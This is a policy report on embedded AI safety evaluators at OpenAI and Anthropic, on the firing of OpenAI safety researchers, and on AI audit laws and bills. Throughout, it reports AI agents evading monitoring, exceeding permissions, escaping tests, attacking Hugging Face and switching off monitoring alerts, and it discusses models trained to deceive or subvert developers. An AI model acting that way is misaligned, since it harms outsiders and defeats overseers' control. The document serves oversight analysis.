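Taken literally, the pledges would go well beyond AAL-1. An employee can watch a training run as it happens, ask a colleague why an alert was closed, and come back next month to see whether anything changed. The pledges were much less clear about publication. Evaluators would "report incidents", but the pledges did not specify to whom. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

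OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants them to examine its safety cases, including whether the team followed the stated conditions and whether training rewarded deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Time for repairs is normal in computer security, where announcing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But it needs a deadline, because otherwise a company can keep an embarrassing finding private indefinitely by delaying the repair.

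### Three weeks inside OpenAI

When Altman made his pledge, OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

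The assessors found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. The weaknesses were in the software around the models, so a team that tested only the models would probably have missed them.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. They had agreed to these terms and expected more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports their explanation that the pilot was never intended to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. There is good reason to keep the full report private, since a detailed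 list of the system's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it. There seems to be less reason to keep readers from knowing how much is missing from the summary.

OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked. By the time the summary appeared, it described an old version, and the public had only OpenAI's own statements about the new one.

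The pilot's access to that one system was deeper than AAL-1 requires. But it gives no more evidence than an AAL-1 assessment would about whether the weaknesses are gone, which is what most readers will want to know. A return visit of a few days could have settled that question.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

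- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of the monitoring system.
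- Goodfire will place researchers at OpenAI who study what happens inside a model, to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.
- Transluce, according to ITPro, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training.

If Apollo's six people all work full time, they will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with about six for METR and Redwood together in the summer pilot. The focus has also shifted to where the July incident began. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Testing a finished model could not settle the claims about training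 or internal use.

Apollo can also see much of the evidence it needs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, reports that Apollo's access includes relevant code and datasets, the results of reinforcement learning runs with the rewards models received, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. However, the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

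The rules on staff are tighter. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and may suggest others. Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that one training task rewarded agents for hiding their errors. If OpenAI has not authorised him as a contact, the researcher must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with him. If he is authorised, she can discuss it with him, but she can publish what he told her only if OpenAI formally attests to it or she can establish it independently, perhaps from the training records. She may be unable to establish it independently if those records come from a run outside the agreed scope.

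When OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It can also explain how redactions affect its findings. Apollo's recourse in a dispute is therefore to make it public. A public refusal would be awkward for OpenAI, so it may often prefer to confirm an uncomfortable fact. But readers could not tell whether OpenAI had refused because the engineer was right, because he was wrong, or because the information was secret.

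These terms are better for assessors than the 2025 contracts, under which they needed OpenAI's advance approval for a whole publication. OpenAI may now ask Apollo to remove confidential details, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. The difficult cases will be findings that are both confidential and unfavourable, such as evidence that a valuable training method teaches models to deceive people.

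Payment differs between assessors. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to offer every assessor payment or free use of its models, neither of which depended on the results, and some declined. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Goodfire has the most obviously commercial relationship. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal suggests some independence, but a firm that writes mainly for its client's engineers is doing more to help make the models safer than to check the client on the public's behalf.

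Several safety researchers said that OpenAI had promised more than this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, called the assessors' access very narrow and said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She compared their position to that of an employee who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues and has no access to Slack.

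OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and can use an existing process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

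Both sides have a point, but the critics are right about the pledge, because access this restricted isn't "employee-like". The absence of standards explains why the first terms are cautious, but not why they exclude internal messages entirely. Trade secrets probably explain that better, since CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI could address most of that concern by sharing only the messages of the team whose run is being assessed. An assessor would learn a lot about why on-call staff let the hacking tests continue on 27 June from the messages they sent each other that day.

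### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had broader access at Anthropic, where it studied a different question. From 12 August to 29 October, it assessed how much Anthropic's own AI models were speeding up the company's research. Such a speedup could lead a developer to dangerous capabilities sooner than its safeguards allow for.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's access to Anthropic, which covered training data, computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

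METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, and in informal polls they estimated that the latest one made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

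METR's headline number was fairly close to what Anthropic had already published. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its document on Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. More importantly, METR's access gave it evidence about what caused the speedup and whether it would continue.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published report, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its conclusions. For example, METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), points out that the analysis of those bottlenecks is among the redactions. METR also says that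 its understanding of them changed several times during the assessment and that it has little confidence in the conclusion. Readers cannot see most of the reasoning behind this forecast, which concerns a very serious risk.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would expose commercial information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR is worried about. His argument is reasonable and may be correct, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome and made the decision alone. It could have shown the unredacted evidence to a second group of experts under the same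 confidentiality rules and let them say publicly whether they agreed with METR.

METR had more freedom to discuss the redactions than it had in the OpenAI pilot. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, an otherwise weak source, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and could disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

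This assessment comes closer to AAL-2 in its access than the OpenAI pilot does, because it used a wide range of internal data to study the whole company. But it covered only one question and did not check whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

METR's work can still put pressure on Anthropic's safety decisions. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, from her reading of the report and of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy. Without METR's work, outsiders would have much less to compare that analysis with.

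An assessor who depends on invitations has a reason to avoid harsh findings, but METR's recent record is mildly reassuring. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic still gave it 11 weeks inside the company from August. It published an embarrassing account of the Hugging Face attack in August, and OpenAI still signed an agreement with it in November. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence because McCandlish says the process that led to the assessment began "earlier in the year", which may have been before the May review. METR is also unusually hard to replace, and a less well-known assessor might not be invited back as easily.

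### How far the pledges have got

McCandlish said that METR's assessment does not count towards Anthropic's pledge. The company's main step so far is its partnership with Accenture, announced on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Many details were still undecided at the time of the announcement.

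Anthropic pays Accenture for this directly, and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture also helps companies and governments deploy AI. Whether it meets the condition on other business depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic's models, so Anthropic and Accenture ought to publish the amount.

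Anthropic also said it was in talks with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funding to try out "elements" of embedded evaluation. METR would avoid the problem of payment, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to CNBC (2026), it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to refuse. But with fewer than 50 full-time staff, it could not keep permanent teams at every frontier developer.

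Anthropic has therefore described broader access than OpenAI has, but for an evaluator that Anthropic pays. Apollo has published enough of the terms of its access to OpenAI for outsiders to see exactly where they fall short of the pledge. Anthropic's access will be easier to judge once its evaluators have published something unfavourable or have had to explain why they could not.

Other developers have mostly offered support. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. The nearest dated commitment for Google, Meta and xAI appears to be the White House accord's promise to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. That promise does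 not require the auditor to work inside the company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

All these arrangements depend on employees who are willing to talk. In early October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question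 the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He called the dismissals "pretextual".

OpenAI rejects this and stands by its original explanation that the three mishandled sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter's request to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and repeated that it would embed outside assessors. It declined to discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

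Both sides say that the handling of information was at issue, and two of the three say that OpenAI mentioned their contact with outside organisations. The two sides disagree about whether that contact broke a clear rule and whether it was the real reason. OpenAI could settle much of this by showing its evidence to someone both sides trust, but until it does, neither outsiders nor its own employees can tell which account is right.

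That uncertainty alone can make employees say less to assessors. If OpenAI is right, employees who follow the rules on sensitive information are safe, but if Korbak is right, even someone whose job is to talk to an assessor can be fired for doing so. A careful employee who doesn't know which is true will probably avoid the subject. In a post carried by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. He is a party to the dispute and was relaying what others had told him, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

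The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it has not, since METR was among the four organisations in November. The approved list in Apollo's agreement may protect the people on it, because they can point to explicit permission to talk, but it leaves other employees more exposed. If one of them approaches Apollo with a worry, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss it properly, and after October few people would take that risk. OpenAI could allow a confidential first conversation on safety matters, with a written list of trade secrets that employees must leave out.

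## What do AI laws and bills require of developers and their auditors?

Apollo's researchers need OpenAI's permission to question its staff, and no American law yet gives them access without it. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws about catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, and California had two more about AI auditors. Most of these laws require a developer to document how it manages risk and to report serious incidents, but they do much less to require checks by anyone outside the company.

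### The laws side by side

| Law | Main safety duties | Who checks | What the authority can order | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The European AI Office, which can test models itself | Fixes to the model, limits on its sale, or its withdrawal | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
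| California SB 53 | Developers publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, and summarise the risks of internal use every three months | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General enforces | Nothing directly; the Attorney General has to go to court | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with a more detailed framework and faster reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General enforces | As in California, enforcement goes through the courts | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | January 2027 |
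| California SB 813 | None for developers; designated verifiers report yearly on their methods and funding | The Government Operations Agency | Suspension of a verifier | Loss of designation | Criteria due by May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | None for developers; auditors register and follow rules on independence | The Government Operations Agency | It can investigate auditors and refer them to the Attorney General | Removal from the registry | Unregistered audits illegal from January 2029 |

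Illinois's SB 315 is similar to California's law but also requires annual audits from 2028. California and New York let developers decide whether to have their safety frameworks audited. Unless Congress acts sooner, Illinois will therefore be the first American test of compulsory audits for these companies.

The laws also cover different developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the EU's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. SB 53 starts at 10²⁶, and its stricter duties apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. For these developers, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, and would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

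### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The AI Act states developers' duties for the most capable models in a few lines. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta did not, so it has to show compliance another way, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies should expect more requests for information and model access.

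The Code divides responsibility for severe risks among several people. A committee of the board, or a similar body, oversees the process. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another senior executive, who should not also run research or products, supports and monitors them. Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the process is adequate, with outside help where appropriate. This structure is close to the three lines of defence that banks use.

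The Code's separation of roles is stricter than some developers have practised. In 2024 Anthropic made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer, so someone else would have to do the monitoring that the Code describes. But the Code spreads responsibility across several executives, while aviation law makes one named person responsible for the whole system.

According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must also give their risk staff enough resources, keep them independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. The rule on incentives could matter a lot, because a risk manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to judge the model safe.

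Outside evaluators, as well as the company's own team, normally have to test each new model. Under the Code, the outsiders should have enough access for the risk they are testing. That may include the model's written reasoning, data on its internal activity and a version with few safeguards, as long as this doesn't endanger the model's security. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. The outside tester of GPT-5 had three weeks, about five business days less than that.

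A developer can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The earlier model must normally have completed the full assessment. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm, find no meaningful rise in the relevant test scores, and know of no other difference that would increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model would often qualify.

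This exemption avoids a lot of pointless testing, but it relies on the developer's own comparison, which is based on fairly light tests. If those tests miss a new ability, the exemption keeps the people most likely to have found it from testing the model. The AI Office can dispute the comparison, but perhaps only after the model is on sale.

The second case is a developer that cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce enough that a developer could search in good faith and find none. A developer could also make its search fail by offering terms that good evaluators refuse.

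The AI Act has a more basic gap that matters for accidents like the one in July 2026. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Code expects developers to assess a model while they are still building it, but the Act may not cover at all a research model that a company never intends to sell, like the one behind most of the July attack. SB 53 handles such models better because it applies once a developer has begun training and covers the risks of internal use.

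### Which incidents count?

All of these laws require incident reports, but their deadlines are quite different. California gives developers 15 days after they discover a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also requires a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, covering the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. This final report is the closest equivalent in these laws to the investigation required by the American chemical rule.

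OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. If the laws had applied to the attack, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it under New York's, 25 July under the EU's and 4 August under California's. It disclosed the attack before all three deadlines, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference.

SB 53's definitions set a high bar for what a developer must report, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A second category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. The escapes of May and June 2026 hurt nobody, so OpenAI could probably have argued that it had no duty to report them, even though a report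 in May would have been the most useful.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty to a wider range of loss-of-control incidents. SB 53 provides for such changes by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). It also lets members of the public report incidents, which helps if an outsider notices one first, as Hugging Face did.

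SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing risk who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities. All employees in California have similar protection when they report what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking by their employer. These rules cover reports to public authorities, so they may not protect an employee fired for talking to METR.

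### Rules for auditors without compulsory audits

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported in September 2026 that Newsom had signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires an AI company to be audited, despite the headline.

SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly makes hiring one optional. Developers have a legal incentive to hire one because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but describes the meaning of the provision as unclear.

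In one earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later draft dropped that presumption and proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety. Legislators removed the commission in August, along with provisions for minimum standards. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed those changes but still called a separate Californian scheme for verifiers premature. BSA has a point, since auditors need a standard to audit against. But designating competent auditors takes time, so a state that waited for perfect standards would have nobody ready to apply them.

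The rules on independence also became weaker during the legislative process. Under SB 813, a verifier may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. That prevents the most direct form of financial pressure, but the company still chooses which verifier to hire the next year. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The version that passed, as summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start negotiating for one as soon as their work on it ends.

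Audit firms may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They also may not audit their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years.

Newsom has since tried to speed up the process. His September order requires the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The White House accord commits its signatories to hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026, so those auditors will start work before California has set its criteria.

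### California's case against OpenAI

When a state's AI law fits an accident poorly, the state can sue under older, broader law, as California did when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. The reported claims do not include a breach of SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that they rest instead on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value.

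Beyond Hugging Face, the complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which, by OpenAI's own account to the state, the company lost control of its agents in tests. IBTimes UK cautions that not all of these cases are confirmed attacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026 and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

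In its deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of its models' escape while assuring the public that its testing had strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

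OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, its stronger safeguards and its continuing cooperation with the Attorney General. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic's agents also escaped from tests and attacked outsiders in 2026. But if the whole industry shares the problem, that is a better reason to adopt a general rule than to excuse one company, particularly if the company had earlier warnings.

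The penalties are hard to predict. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be:

80 incidents × 2 entities × $2,500 = $400,000

This sum would be trivial for OpenAI. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* gives the same figure for the value of the free computing credits OpenAI gave METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The total could be far larger if the court counts every misleading statement, or every customer who heard one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but the profit from a research model that nobody could buy may be difficult to determine.

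A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. To get one, the state has to persuade a judge that the safeguards were inadequate, and no rule specifies what would have been adequate. A requirement like the chemical industry's pre-startup review would narrow the argument to whether OpenAI tested the rebuilt environment before restarting and has a record of the test. The state served its subpoena in October and sued in November, and no court has ruled yet.

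### Should private verifiers do the inspecting?

Nobody in the debate over new laws seriously proposes leaving inspection to lawsuits. The main disagreement is about who should examine developers beforehand.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, favours what she calls regulatory markets, in which the government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the government's goals. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a related scheme called private governance, which developers can choose to join in return for some protection from lawsuits. He compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned his idea into model legislation.

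The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management. The verifiers would report to federal overseers, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Fathom (2026) praises the bill for setting one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and letting competing verifiers improve their methods.

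The best argument for this is that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the people building it, and any testing method written into law would soon be out of date. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its own policy support the second point.

AI Frontiers' essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which would give verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The objection is well founded. Even METR, which takes no fees from AI companies, feels some of this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that they get invited back, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

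Supporters reply that a lenient verifier risks its licence. Whether that is enough depends on how the government would find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient report saves a verifier a contract worth $10 million, and that losing its licence would cost it $100 million. If its leniency comes to light only after a catastrophe, with a 1% chance of one during the contract, the expected cost of being lenient is:

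1% × $100 million = $1 million

A verifier that considers only money should be lenient. If officials instead repeat enough of its tests to have a 20% chance of catching it, the expected cost of leniency rises to $20 million and honesty becomes more profitable. A market in verifiers can therefore work, but disasters are too rare to keep the verifiers honest. The market needs officials who can check the verifiers' work, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let the government do without.

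The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, which gives it a strong reason to examine the developer closely. Nuclear operators already have an insurer that considers safety grades when it sets premiums. But the policy limit and the insurer's capital cap its losses, and an AI catastrophe might cost many times more. Insurers would also have no accident history to help them price the largest risks. Insurance looks more useful for smaller and more frequent damage, such as an agent breaking into another company's servers, than for catastrophes.

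Connecticut's new AI law sets up a multi-year pilot of private verification, under which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. Because only willing companies will take part, the pilot will provide more evidence about whether verifiers can do the work than about how they treat a developer that resents them.

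### Or should the government do it itself?

The American AI Security Act, another federal bill, would use government reviewers. Its supporters can point out that a developer cannot choose a lenient reviewer or threaten to take its business elsewhere. A government reviewer also has less reason to fear losing access, because the law can compel the developer to grant access.

The usual reply is that the government lacks the staff. Money may be less of an obstacle than it seems. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the House draft the FRONTIER Act emerged from would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That would buy plenty of computing power, but government pay scales might still put off the researchers the center needs.

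Governments also have their own interests. The FAA's managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts, and California has a financial stake in its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, which is somewhat reassuring, but a state-employed reviewer could come under pressure during a recession.

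Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would still be private, but they would register with the government and report to the Commerce Department. If the reports reach officials directly, a developer could no longer keep an embarrassing finding from everyone who could act on it. This would be a real improvement on the private agreements of 2026, but it doesn't settle who chooses the evaluator, which is the main issue in the objection about referees. Anthropic also has an interest in how lenient the rules for its own industry are.

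In its November report, a panel advising Newsom proposed a compromise that seems better than either pure version. California would license verifiers and could revoke their licences, and it would consider having state officials assign evaluations to them instead of letting developers hire their own. This resembles the reform in the Gujarat audit experiment, where a third party chose the auditor. Hadfield herself sat on the panel, along with Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. With state assignment, verifiers would no longer compete for developers' favour, as they would in a regulatory market, but they could still compete for assignments by showing the state that they find more problems.

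Government inspectors and private verifiers also face the same technical problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. For example, neither could rely on the results if a model recognised that it was being tested.

### Who may order a developer to stop?

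The power to identify a danger is separate from the power to stop the work, and the proposals assign these powers differently. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to suspend to a judge.

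UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the middle course that California's panel chose. Under the proposal, which is not binding until the legislature acts, state officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, and a court would review it afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate what happened.

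Requiring a judge's order first protects a company from a government that wants to punish it for political reasons, a risk some people will find more credible than a rogue model. But it also slows the government down. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. A judge can issue a temporary order faster than that, but only if government lawyers already have evidence the judge can understand, and in July even OpenAI did not know what was happening.

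The harm from a mistaken order also depends on what it stops. Pausing a training run for three days wastes little besides computing time, but switching off a model that hospitals and banks use every day could do serious damage. It would therefore make sense to let officials pause training and internal use for a few days on their own authority, and to require a judge's approval for anything longer and for most orders affecting the public.

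Emergency powers would not have helped much with the earlier warnings at OpenAI, because an agent that had reached the internet in May without doing visible damage would hardly have counted as an imminent catastrophe. Fathom is enthusiastic about the FRONTIER Act but makes a similar criticism of it. It wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Ordinary safety inspectors have that kind of power, and it is the power most clearly missing from the federal proposal.

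### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

None of the federal safety bills had become law by the start of December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January lapses and has to be reintroduced.

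Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. According to Trahan's office, the original bill would have moved the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. In the most important change, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI to build its next models.

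Losing Obernolte's support would seriously hurt a bill's chances. President Trump opposes new limits on AI development and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The original FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and some Republicans have backed other safety measures, so a deal is possible but far from likely on current numbers.

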